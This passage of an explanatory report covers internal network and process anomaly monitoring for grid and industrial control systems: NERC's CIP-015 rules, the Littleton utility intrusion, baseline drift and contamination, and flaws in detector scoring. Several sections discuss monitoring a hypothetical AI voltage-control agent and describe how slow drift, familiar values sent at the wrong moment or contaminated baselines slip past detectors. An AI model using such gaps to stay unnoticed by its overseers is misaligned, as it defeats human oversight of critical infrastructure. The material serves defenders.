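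NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the standard, gives an example for a control centre. The operator copies traffic from the central switch, because nearly all traffic passes through it, but leaves out the large nightly backups. It adds a second feed for the main servers, which exchange messages that never reach the central switch. It does not monitor the switch that connects the staff's workstations, partly because workstations do not normally communicate with each other and partly because each one already keeps detailed logs. This is a sensible way to limit the data collected, but if two workstations did exchange messages through their own switch, the network data would not show it and the operator would have to rely on the logs.

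Part 1.2 requires at least one method of detecting anomalous activity in those feeds. Part 1.3 requires a method of evaluating any detected activity and deciding how to respond, which may mean investigating, starting the incident response plan, adjusting the detector or doing nothing.

R2 requires operators to keep data on anomalous activity at least until they have finished acting on it, and R3 requires them to protect the data they collect from unauthorised deletion or changes. R2 does not require them to keep data on normal traffic, which saves storage but could make a slow failure hard to reconstruct. If an agent's commands worsened over six months without setting off an alarm, the operator might have deleted the early ones as normal. NERC notes that summaries of connections are cheap to store and lose their value slowly, while full recordings are expensive to store and lose their value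 quickly. Keeping only a log of commands would be a reasonable compromise for an operator that uses agents.

### Methods required, baseline optional

FERC asked for baselines in 2023, but requirement R1 does not make them mandatory. NERC's text mentions baselines only in a list of evidence that an operator might show an auditor for Part 1.2. The list includes documentation of a traffic baseline and ends with documentation of "other methods". FERC still concluded in Order 907 that the standard met all three of its aims.

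Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* contrasts CIP-015-1, which it describes as introducing behavioural baselining, with an older standard, CIP-010-4, under which operators record each machine's configuration, such as its operating system and firmware. The distinction is useful because people in the industry easily confuse the two kinds of baseline. A configuration baseline would show that someone had installed new software on a server, but not that the server had begun to contact a substation. However, the article overstates how compulsory behavioural baselines are.

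NERC defines "anomalous" broadly, as unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined traffic, and says the word does not refer to products marketed as anomaly detection. It accepts those products, which learn a baseline, but also lists signature-based detection, which compares traffic with known attack patterns. Georgoulis tells operators to consider their own definition of "anomalous".

The standard doesn't set a minimum catch rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a limit on detection delay. Its table of violations for R1 covers operators that have no data feed, no detection method or no evaluation method, but not those whose methods work badly. NERC allowed this latitude because networks differ and a rule that named a technology would soon be out of date. Two utilities can therefore both comply while one detects far more than the other.

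The choice of detection method matters a good deal to an operator with AI agents, because signatures describe known attacks and are unlikely to match a mistake that an agent makes with its own valid access.

### Building a traffic baseline

An operator first needs to collect data on its network traffic. A tap, a device that sits on a network cable, can copy every packet, but installing one usually requires an outage. A mirror port on a switch sends the monitor a copy of passing traffic, with small losses. Switches, routers and firewalls also produce flow records, which show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. NERC considers flow records a good fit for scattered sites with slow connections. Many substations fit this description, so operators may end up monitoring them with flow records, which don't show the commands the substations carry out.

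Suppose a control centre has 60 devices on its network. They could form 1,770 pairs, but perhaps only 150 pairs ever exchange messages, because each device has a fixed job. The baseline lists those pairs and the protocols, commands and timing for each. One entry might record that the main server reads measurements from the controller at substation 14 every four seconds over DNP3, a protocol common in the power industry, and sends the controller an open or close command about twice a month.

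This regularity makes the method work better on control networks than in offices, where people visit new websites and install new programs all the time. Taking a reading every four seconds requires 900 requests an hour. If lost and repeated messages make the hourly count vary by about 5, then 60 extra requests are twelve times the usual variation. An office computer might also average 900 requests an hour but vary by 300, so 60 more would not stand out.

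Rare but legitimate connections cause the most trouble. Suppose there are 20 of them, such as a supplier's update or a test of the backup server, and each occurs at random about once every 90 days. A 30-day baseline recording has a probability of e^(−30/90), or about 72%, of missing any given one, so it will miss about 14 of the 20. At first, these missing connections will cause a false alarm roughly every six days. Even a 90-day recording would miss about seven. Staff can reduce the number missing by manually adding known connections from the maintenance calendar. NERC lists a high rate of false alarms before tuning as a known limitation of such systems.

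NERC also allows operators to suppress alarms, and sometimes data collection, during maintenance, storms and grid disturbances. This is understandable, because a storm can trigger hundreds of alarms that nobody has time to read. But an agent that copes badly with storms would make its mistakes while alarms were suppressed. It would be safer to keep collecting data throughout and suppress only the types of alarm that a storm is known to cause.

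### An AI agent with its own account

A hypothetical voltage-control agent reads measurements from a database every five minutes and sends a new voltage setting to each of 12 substation controllers, or 144 settings an hour. It has its own account, so the operator can limit or revoke its access without changing anyone else's.

The agent should run on its own machine with its own network address, because a separate account alone does not make its traffic easy to pick out. Network monitors mostly work with addresses, and some industrial protocols carry no user name, including Modbus, which NERC tells operators to check. If the agent shares a server with other software, its commands will mix with theirs in the baseline.

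The agent's location also affects what the operator has to monitor. CISA and its partners place language-model agents on the business network, and CIP-015-2 excludes traffic to or from devices that the security standards do not cover. An agent there might reach the control system through an intermediate login server. FERC notes that such servers count as access-control systems, so their traffic to the control system should fall under the new rule. That traffic would carry the login server's address, though, so the monitoring system would have to separate the agent's sessions from those of engineers using the same server.

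When the agent runs on a dedicated machine, flow records alone make some failures easy to detect. If the agent contacts a thirteenth controller, the baseline has no entry for that pair. If it opens a remote-desktop session, the protocol is new. If a software fault makes it resend every setting five times, the hourly count rises from 144 to 720.

Flow records alone don't show what a message does. In Modbus, a request to read one stored value and a request to change it are both 12 bytes long, so if an agent that had only ever read from a controller began changing its settings, the flow records might look almost the same. To catch this, the monitor has to open each message and read the command, the target and the value, which engineers call deep packet inspection. It can then raise an alarm at the agent's first write command, or at any voltage setting the agent has never sent before. According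 to NERC's commentary, internal monitoring works best when the tools can decode industrial protocols. The monitor generally can't read encrypted messages unless the operator gives it the keys or places it where the messages are already decrypted.

Suppose the agent normally sends settings between 136 and 141 kilovolts. On a hot afternoon with heavy demand, the right setting for one substation is 140, but the agent sends 137. The connection, protocol, command and timing are normal, and so is the value, which the agent sends on many mild days. Inspecting the message won't reveal the mistake, because the value is wrong only for the conditions at that moment.

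Process data can supply those conditions. A model that estimates the setting from demand and the state of nearby lines might predict 140 kilovolts, with a usual spread of 0.5. The residual is then 3 kilovolts and the anomaly score is 6, well above most thresholds. The same approach helps with switching. An otherwise harmless command to open a breaker may overload a neighbouring line when another line is out for repair, and only a calculation that includes the repair can detect this.

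| What the agent does | Flow records | Command inspection | Process data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a new controller | Detected | Detected | Only if the process changes |
| Sends five times as many settings | Detected | Detected | Only if the process changes |
| Changes a value it used to only read | Probably missed | Detected | Late, from the effect |
| Sends a familiar value at the wrong time | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the model is good |

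The last entry in the table depends on where the model and its data come from. A model trained on the agent's own past settings would also have learned the agent's mistakes, and one that shares a faulty sensor with the agent would match the wrong setting. An independent calculation with separate measurements avoids both problems, but it costs more, and small utilities may not have the staff to maintain it.

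NERC describes internal monitoring as a mainly passive control, meaning it observes traffic without blocking it. Even a correct alarm may therefore come too late, since a breaker has probably opened by the time the monitor flags the command to open it. Operators can add blocking, but the standard doesn't require it, and blocking a correct command can also do harm.

### A utility intrusion found by a phone call

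The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve two small towns in Massachusetts. In November 2023, the utility learned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into its network. No AI agent was involved, but the case is useful because the utility already had network sensors and its managers have spoken openly about what happened.

Nick Lawler, the general manager, told the American Public Power Association that an FBI agent phoned him on a Friday afternoon the week before Thanksgiving. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 victims and asked him to click a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam, and a call to the local FBI office did not fully convince him otherwise. Federal agents arrived at his office the following Monday.

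TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* dates the start of the intrusion to February 2023, so the intruders had been inside for about nine months. Lawler told Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that they got in through a firewall flaw. The utility's network was also flat, so anyone with administrator credentials could reach all of it.

Lawler remembers the sensors having been there for a month or two, but CyberInsider's *Chinese state hackers maintained year-long access to U.S. electric utility network* dates their installation to August and adds that the supplier's threat-hunting service was not yet fully connected. Either way, the sensors were in place for weeks while the intruders were on the network, and the first warning came from the FBI. This is weak evidence against the technology because the setup was unfinished, but it shows why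 Part 1.3 of the standard matters, since a sensor is of little use until somebody evaluates what it records.

The data proved valuable once staff and the supplier looked at it. Lawler says the sensors confirmed the extent of the intrusion and showed when and where the intruders had moved. Dragos (2025), which supplied the sensors, reports that they revealed movement close to the control systems through file-sharing and remote-desktop connections. Federal officials then asked to keep watching the intruders, which left the network exposed for about a month longer before the utility rebuilt it. Dragos found no theft of sensitive customer data.

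The intruders at Littleton arrived months before the sensors, so a learned baseline would probably have included their regular connections, while a written list of permitted connections would not have. Josh DeTerra, the utility's supervising engineer, seems to have valued the system for much the same reason. In the Dragos account, he singles out the ability to see which addresses "should or shouldn't be talking to each other".

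The new standards would not have required Littleton to install any of this. The utility has no power plants and is not part of the bulk electric system, so it falls outside both versions of CIP-015. It was receiving the sensors through a cooperative agreement between the American Public Power Association and the US Department of Energy.

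## Outdated and contaminated baselines on industrial testbeds

The Littleton intruders would probably have contaminated any baseline learned while they were there. A clean baseline can also go out of date as the plant changes. Operators rarely find out how much either problem weakens detection, because they don't know which of their past readings were abnormal. Researchers can measure this on a testbed, a small working copy of a plant where they stage attacks and record when each one began and ended.

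Much of the published work uses three testbeds. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down treatment plant with 51 signals. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) describes SWaT's main dataset as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 41 attacks. WADI (Water Distribution) is a small version of a city's supply network. According to *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023), WADI has 69 sensor readings and 54 actuator states, and its dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. HAI connects real control hardware to a simulator and has 79 signals.

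SWaT is probably the most used of these datasets, but *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that papers almost never state which version they used. This matters because one long attack in the SWaT data can reverse a result.

### From residual to alarm

In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide a detector into a model that gives one residual per signal, a scoring function that combines the residuals into a single anomaly score, and a threshold. They tested each of ten models with four scoring functions and found that the scoring function often mattered more than the model. On SWaT, the same simple model's performance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the scoring function.

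Combining 51 residuals is harder than it looks, because some signals are noisier than others and many of them move together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both. It measures how far a set of residuals lies from its usual average, in units of its usual spread, and it gives more weight to combinations that rarely occur:

D = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment, μ is their mean during normal operation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each residual varies and how strongly each pair varies together. With a single signal, D is the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation.

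Suppose a pump's flow and power residuals each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both residuals are 2, then D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 4.2 and D is about 2, which is unremarkable. If flow is 2 below the prediction and power is 2 above it, then D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80 and D is about 9. The residuals are the same size in both cases, but in the second the pump is probably failing, because it uses more power than predicted to move less water.

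### When normal operation changes

The averages and covariances in this formula are a baseline, and they can go out of date even if the model behind the residuals stays the same. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using the stored residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. Four (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) use neural networks, and the fifth, GeCo, derives explicit models of the process from normal operation. The researchers scored every moment with half the squared Mahalanobis distance and set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data, so about 1% of later normal readings should have raised an alarm.

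| Detector on SWaT | Normal timestamps flagged | Attack timestamps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GDN | 79.6% | 93.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| TranAD | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| NSIBF | 80.3% | 94.1% |
| GeCo | 1.3% | 68.8% |

The four neural detectors catch over 90% of the attack timestamps, but only because they flag nearly everything. Attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT test recording, so only about 14% of these detectors' alarms would be true, and staff would learn almost nothing from an alarm. Close to 90% of GeCo's alarms would be true.

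Shi and colleagues do not identify the physical cause of the shift. *DAICS* (2020) gives an example of this kind of shift. Pump P102 has a single state throughout SWaT's normal training data but takes on a second state during normal operation in the test data. A detector trained on that data will flag the second state as an anomaly, although nothing is wrong with the pump.

The baselines also went out of date in different ways. GDN's scores for normal readings climbed during the SWaT recording until they were about 10,000 times the expected level. On WADI they jumped in a single step, and on HAI they stayed close to the training level. Even on HAI, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.2% in a separate test of GDN. With one reading every ten seconds, that raises false alarms from about 43 to about 189 a day.

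### Updating only where it helps

The obvious response to an outdated baseline is to relearn it. To measure whether this helps, Shi and colleagues used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack timestamp has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means every attack timestamp ranks above every normal one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a good AUC and still raise far too many alarms. For example, NSIBF had an AUC of 0.836 on SWaT but flagged 80% of normal timestamps.

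The researchers' software recalculated the averages and covariances every hour from the residuals in a 12-hour window that had ended an hour earlier. It skipped the recalculation when alarms were unusually frequent. The researchers compared this method with leaving the baseline unchanged and with updating it only where a screening test indicated they should.

The screening test needs no attack labels. It splits the recording into one-hour blocks, takes the median score in each block, and then the median of those medians. It divides the result by the score expected if the baseline still fitted. The baseline stays in place if the ratio is below 3, and an update is considered if it is above 10. Using medians keeps a short burst of high scores from triggering an update.

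| Policy | Mean AUC over 15 detector–dataset pairs | Pairs improved by at least 0.01 | Pairs worsened by at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | – | – |
| Always update | 0.759 | 4 | 9 |
| Update where the screen advises it | 0.809 | 4 | 2 |

Updating every baseline was barely better than doing nothing, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The three WADI detectors that the screen flagged gained between 0.20 and 0.34. Updating also worsened all eight pairs whose baselines the screen would have kept, and GeCo on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, which is close to guessing.

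The result for selective updating is promising but has a major limitation. The screen required each whole recording, which an operator does not have while the plant is running. Shi and colleagues also chose the limits of 3 and 10 after looking at the three GDN cases, although selective updating still scored higher on the other twelve pairs (0.805, against 0.759 for never updating and 0.747 for always updating). In a pilot on a chemical plant that works in short batches, updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings that the screen flagged and worsened them on 8.

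### How an update absorbs an attack

The longest attack in the SWaT data lasted about ten hours and makes up about 70% of the attack timestamps that Shi and colleagues scored. Seven hours into the attack, half of the 12-hour window is attack data. The share reaches three-quarters by the end of the attack, and the last attack data leaves the window 13 hours later. The attack's scores fall as the new baseline includes more of it, and normal operation starts to look anomalous when it resumes.

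Hourly updates, made regardless of alarms, lowered FuSAGNet's AUC on SWaT from 0.848 to 0.709. When the researchers excluded the ten-hour attack from scoring, the same kind of updating raised the AUC of all four neural detectors by between 0.125 and 0.328. The updates therefore improved detection of the shorter attacks but worsened detection of the long one.

This probably explains an apparent conflict with Garg and colleagues, who found that scoring functions with a moving baseline clearly beat those with a fixed one. Their SWaT test recording is 35,350 seconds (nearly ten hours) shorter than the one Kim and colleagues list, and its longest attack lasts 28 minutes, so it seems to leave out the ten-hour attack. Their moving baseline was also an average across a window of 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours), so a half-hour attack hardly affects it. On spacecraft data, where the average anomaly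 lasted half as long as the window, their moving baseline did worse than the fixed one. They acknowledge that a moving baseline can adapt to anomalies.

### A moving baseline and a slow fault

A sensible window would be much longer than any fault it has to catch, but no practical window is long enough for a fault that develops steadily over months.

Suppose a signal starts at zero and drifts upward by r a day, so that on day t it stands at r × t. The baseline is the mean of the previous W days. Those days run from t − W to t − 1, and their midpoint is (W + 1) ÷ 2 days ago, so once the drift has lasted longer than the window, the baseline stands at r × (t − (W + 1) ÷ 2). Subtracting this from the signal leaves a gap of

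r × (W + 1) ÷ 2.

The gap grows during the first W days and then stays the same, however far the signal has moved.

For the maintenance forecaster described earlier, r was 0.025 standard deviations a day. With a 30-day window, the gap settles at 0.025 × 31 ÷ 2 = 0.39 standard deviations, or about an hour and a half of forecast downtime. This is below the CUSUM chart's daily allowance of 0.5, so without random scatter the chart never raises an alarm, whereas with a fixed baseline it raised one on day 40. After a year, the forecasts are 36.5 hours too high, which nearly doubles their original average of 40 hours.

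Random scatter improves detection slightly. Judging by the run lengths for similar shifts, a lasting gap of 0.39 standard deviations would set off the CUSUM chart roughly every two months. But anyone investigating would compare the latest forecasts with last month's and find them only an hour and a half higher. At a tenth of the drift rate, the gap is 0.04 standard deviations, and the alarms would be hard to tell from ordinary false alarms.

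More generally, without scatter the chart misses any steady drift of up to 2k ÷ (W + 1) a day, where k is the allowance and W is the window length in days. A longer window lowers that limit. With a 60-day window, the gap could reach 0.76 standard deviations, and the alarm would come on day 56. But the baseline would take 60 days to adjust fully to a new pump or a corrected model, and the chart would raise false alarms for part of that time. This is a simple case of the trade-off that Helm and colleagues found in their simulated agents.

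### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original baseline beside the moving one. The moving baseline catches sudden changes, and the gap between the two shows how far normal behaviour has drifted. If the forecaster's daily errors are independent, a 30-day mean is uncertain by about 0.7 hours, so a reasonable rule would be to investigate when the moving mean is more than 2.2 hours (about three times that uncertainty) from the frozen value. At the drift of 0.1 hours a day, the gap passes this threshold on day 38.

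The frozen copy raises more false alarms as it goes out of date, and the neural detectors on SWaT show how many there can be. It therefore makes more sense to trigger a review when the baselines diverge than to connect the frozen copy directly to the control room's alarms.

In such a review, an engineer looks for a reason for the change before accepting a new baseline. For P102, somebody who knows the plant could confirm that the second pump state is normal. For the worn pump at the water works, the maintenance log would show no new equipment or settings that could explain the extra electricity, so the engineer would refuse the update. Reviews take time, and nobody can review hourly updates, which come to 168 a week for each detector, so an operator who wants reviews has to update less often. A screen like the one from Shi and colleagues could help decide which baselines to review first,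 but a sustained attack raises its ratio just as a harmless change does, so the engineer still has to find the cause.

An engineer also needs to check whether the new version still detects attacks, even if it predicts normal behaviour better. In one experiment on HAI, Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to GDN that reduced its error on normal data by 27%. The share of attack timestamps caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 67% to 72% when they kept the old baseline, but fell to 50% when they refitted the baseline to the new residuals, a step that many teams would treat as routine.

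Pausing updates while alarms are frequent takes less human effort, because software can do it alone. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the software skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores exceeded a recent high-score limit. After 24 skipped updates in a row, it allowed one anyway, because a harmless but permanent change could otherwise freeze the baseline indefinitely. The pause raised FuSAGNet's AUC on SWaT from 0.709 to 0.920 but made no difference for TranAD or GeCo. An attack that lasts longer than a day could outlast the pause.

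The pause has a more basic weakness with slow faults, because it relies on alarms to stop the updates. The drifting forecaster raises few or no alarms, so the software would keep updating the baseline throughout the drift.

Updating only the baseline's threshold is sometimes enough. On SWaT, basing NSIBF's threshold on the previous 12 hours cut its false-alarm rate from 80.3% to 3.3%. NSIBF still detected 71.1% of attack timestamps, compared with 40.2% under a full baseline update that paused during alarms. With the same threshold change, GDN had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and detected only 16.4% of attack timestamps. An operator would have to test both kinds of update on its own data.

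### Attacks in the training data

All these remedies assume that the original baseline was clean. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested the effect of contaminated baselines. They trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, then trained them again after contaminating it. In different runs, they added randomly chosen attack readings labelled as normal, added attack readings that resembled normal operation, or put random noise into some of the normal readings. They contaminated the data at levels of 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data and repeated every run with three random seeds.

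This can easily happen by accident. Someone may forget to label an incident, record its start time wrongly or merge two data exports without checking them. In SWaT, 1% of the normal training data is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of operation.

The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the share of attack readings caught). The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

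| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Attack readings missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
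| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after compression to a few main patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

A small amount of contamination caused most of the damage to the best detectors. At 1% contamination with random attack readings, the F1 score fell from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder, from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, and from 0.848 to 0.335 for k-nearest neighbours. Random noise had little effect at the one strength Ozbek and colleagues tried.

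The difference probably comes from how the detectors work. For k-nearest neighbours, five attack readings in the training data are enough to make a similar attack look normal, however many normal readings are stored with them. PCA summarises all the data in a few broad patterns, which a small group of attack readings hardly changes. However, PCA missed 31% of attack readings even with clean training data. The isolation forest missed 42% with clean data, and contamination did not make it worse.

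The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings between training and testing at random, so the contaminated training data may include an attack reading taken a second before a nearly identical one in the test data. In a real plant, the next attack would probably differ more from the one in the baseline. But if the contamination is a continuing fault, such as a worn pump, the later readings would resemble the earlier ones.

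The experiment also favoured the detectors because the researchers set each threshold with clean, correctly labelled data that included attacks, which few operators have. The results could have been worse if an unnoticed fault had contaminated this data too. The study covers only one testbed, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others, so the ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere.

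PCA or a one-class SVM seems safer than the detector with the best published score when an operator cannot confirm that the training data is clean. Running one of them alongside a more sensitive detector would also help, because a fault that only the simpler one flags could indicate contaminated training data.

### Point adjustment

Published scores on these testbeds can also mislead because many papers use a scoring practice called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one reading during an attack, the researchers count every reading in that attack as caught before they calculate the F1 score. A single alarm during a ten-minute attack on SWaT, which records one reading a second, then counts as 600 correct detections.

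The practice has a sensible motive, since an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that in a real plant, whether the detector caught an event matters far more than how many readings were above the threshold. But the adjustment can greatly change a result. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 score of one set of alarms from 0.32 to 0.85.

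Kim and colleagues compared a detector that assigned every reading a random number with seven published methods, and showed that such scores can mean little. Of the published methods, GDN scored highest on both water testbeds.

| | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

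A random detector can get a high adjusted score because flagging one reading in an attack earns it credit for the whole attack. If it flags each reading with probability q, the chance that it flags at least one in an attack of L readings is 1 − (1 − q)^L. Garg and colleagues found that a random detector got its best adjusted score on WADI, 0.961, when it flagged only 0.17% of readings. At that rate, it has a 64% chance of detecting a ten-minute attack and a 95% chance of detecting a 29-minute one, with almost no false alarms. It is practically certain to detect the ten-hour attack on SWaT, which contains most of the attack readings in that dataset.

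Each F1 score that Kim and colleagues compared, adjusted or not, uses the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. An operator could find that threshold only after the attacks had happened and been labelled. GDN's unadjusted score of 0.81 on SWaT is therefore compatible with the 80% false-alarm rate that Shi and colleagues measured when they set GDN's threshold from normal training data.

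Researchers have since proposed stricter measures. Kim and colleagues suggest giving credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags at least a chosen share of it. Garg and colleagues calculate recall over attacks but precision over individual readings, which cuts the random detector's score on WADI to 0.13, compared with 0.53 for their best model. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacement measures on other datasets and found that a single run of a random detector seldom came close to the best real one. But several of the measures fail if someone runs a random detector many times and reports only the best result. With one measure, the best of three random runs scored at least 90% as high as the best real detector on a quarter of the series in the main benchmark.

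Point adjustment also hides detection delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives formal examples in which an early alarm and a late one get the same adjusted recall. An alarm in the last minute of the ten-hour attack would count as much as one in the first. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not reward early detection either, and the AUC gives the first and last minutes of an attack equal weight. An operator choosing a detector for a slowly failing pump would have to work out from the individual alarms how long after each fault began the first alarm came.

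## Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

Many published scores on the water testbeds depend on thresholds researchers chose after the attacks. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, avoided this by fixing the false-alarm rate before he saw any results. He then measured what 11 detectors caught at that rate on a simulator and at a working plant.

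Blakely works at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. His simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant that has been a research benchmark for about thirty years. The real plant is a test loop for liquid sodium, which some advanced nuclear reactors use as a coolant. The simulator has 53 signals and the real plant has 143. Both supply a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29. Blakely used 0.1% as his main limit, but he lets each control room decide how many alarms it can handle.

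### The detectors and the disturbances

| Family | Detectors | What raises the anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hotelling's T², PCA, isolation forest | Readings far from their usual values or combinations |
| Classical | Change-point detection | Readings that change unusually fast or erratically |
| Neural | Autoencoder, LSTM forecaster | Readings that a neural network reconstructs or predicts badly |
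| Dependency | Bayesian network, dependency-violation detector | Signals that no longer move together as usual |
| Causal | DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS, PCMCI+ | Changes in a learned map of which signals influence which |

Hotelling's T² is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, applied here to readings instead of residuals. The causal detectors need far more computing time than the others, so Blakely gave them only 20 to 30 signals each, and the Bayesian network 25. These detectors cannot catch faults in instruments they don't monitor.

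Blakely copied records of normal operation, altered the copies in nine ways and tested whether detectors trained on the originals would flag the altered readings. He designed the alterations to represent cyber attacks, but several could equally come from a failing sensor or a faulty AI agent. The alteration most like an agent's mistake is a series of small, occasional changes to settings, each of which an operator might have made.

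Blakely defined four tiers of severity for each disturbance, based on a permitted range for each signal. In tier 1, the altered readings fall where normal readings usually do. Tier 2 readings are often far from normal but stay inside the permitted range. Tier 3 readings cluster near the ends of the range, and tier 4 readings can go past them, although in most of the tests the software moved such values back inside. The tiers overlap, so an individual tier 1 reading can be further from normal than a tier 3 one. Blakely reports mainly on tier 2, where a detector could find abnormal readings that wouldn't trigger a limit alarm.

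### Results at three false alarms a day

The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Two of the disturbances need equipment that the simulator lacks.

| What a monitor would record | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural | Plant: classical | Plant: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow readings swing up and down | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
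| Small, occasional changes to settings | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A control loop becomes unstable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related readings shift together | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Readings become noisier and less precise | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A sensor drifts slowly and drops out at times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Earlier readings appear in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
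| Several temperature readings move together | – | – | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Readings stick at an unusual value | – | – | 1.00 | 0.10 |

On the simulator, the classical detectors flagged every altered reading in six of the seven disturbances. At the plant they did so in five of the same seven, and the share they flagged for the swinging flow fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural detectors' scores dropped much more and never exceeded 0.12 at the plant. The other families also did worse there. For the drifting sensor, the best dependency detector's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 and the best causal detector's from 1.00 to 0.17.

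A detector with a low detection rate may still be useful, because the rate counts individual readings and staff need only notice the disturbance. If the flow swings for an hour, a rate of 0.06 means about seven flagged readings out of 120, and a rate of 0.00 means none. In normal operation, a detector that scores every reading would flag one about every eight hours, so staff might well investigate seven alarms in an hour, provided they don't all come in one short burst.

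The high figures are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best detector in each family. This favours the classical family, which has four members to the neural family's two, and an operator would not know in advance which of the four to rely on. Change-point detection, for example, had a perfect AUC on four disturbances at the plant. But its AUC was 0.500 when related readings shifted by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. It fell to about 0.44 when readings stuck at one value, because they varied even less than normal ones and the detector ranked them as less suspicious. PCA, which compares levels, handled stuck readings well. Running all four classical detectors would cover these gaps, but with a budget of 0.1% each, they could raise up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

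The success of such old methods seems to have been a surprise. In *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely (2026) planned in April to test eight detectors and predicted that the main ones would miss changes that look acceptable individually but add up. PCA, Hotelling's T² and the isolation forest were added later. At least two of the perfect scores at the plant must come from these three, because change-point detection, the only other classical method, failed on both disturbances.

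### Why the ranking carried over and the rates did not

Blakely also ranked the detectors from best to worst on each process and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 at the 0.1% budget and positive at every other budget he tried, although about 22% of the pairs of detectors changed places. This is weak evidence because the ranking includes only ten detectors. The result could easily be chance if only tier 2 counts, and Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

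He doesn't identify what lowered the rates at the plant. One plausible explanation is that a detector's rank depends largely on what it measures, which is the same on the simulator and at the plant, while its detection rate also depends on how much normal readings vary. Suppose a disturbance on a simulator raises detector A's score by 6 standard deviations and detector B's by 4. A threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate lies 3.09 standard deviations above the normal mean, so A flags 99.8% of the altered readings and B flags 82%. At a plant where the scores vary twice as much in normal operation, the same disturbance raises them by only 3 and 2 of the plant's standard deviations. With the same false-alarm rate, A then flags 46% and B flags 14%. A is still the better detector, but the simulator results alone aren't enough to predict either rate at the plant.

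The type of failure affected the detectors' ranking more than the choice of plant did. The median Kendall's coefficient, another measure of agreement, was 0.60 when Blakely compared the two processes under the same disturbance, but 0.42 to 0.48 when he compared two disturbances within one process. An operator could therefore use a simulator to shortlist detectors, as long as the simulated failures resemble the ones the operator is worried about. Detection rates would still have to be measured on the plant's own data.

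### The limit alarm

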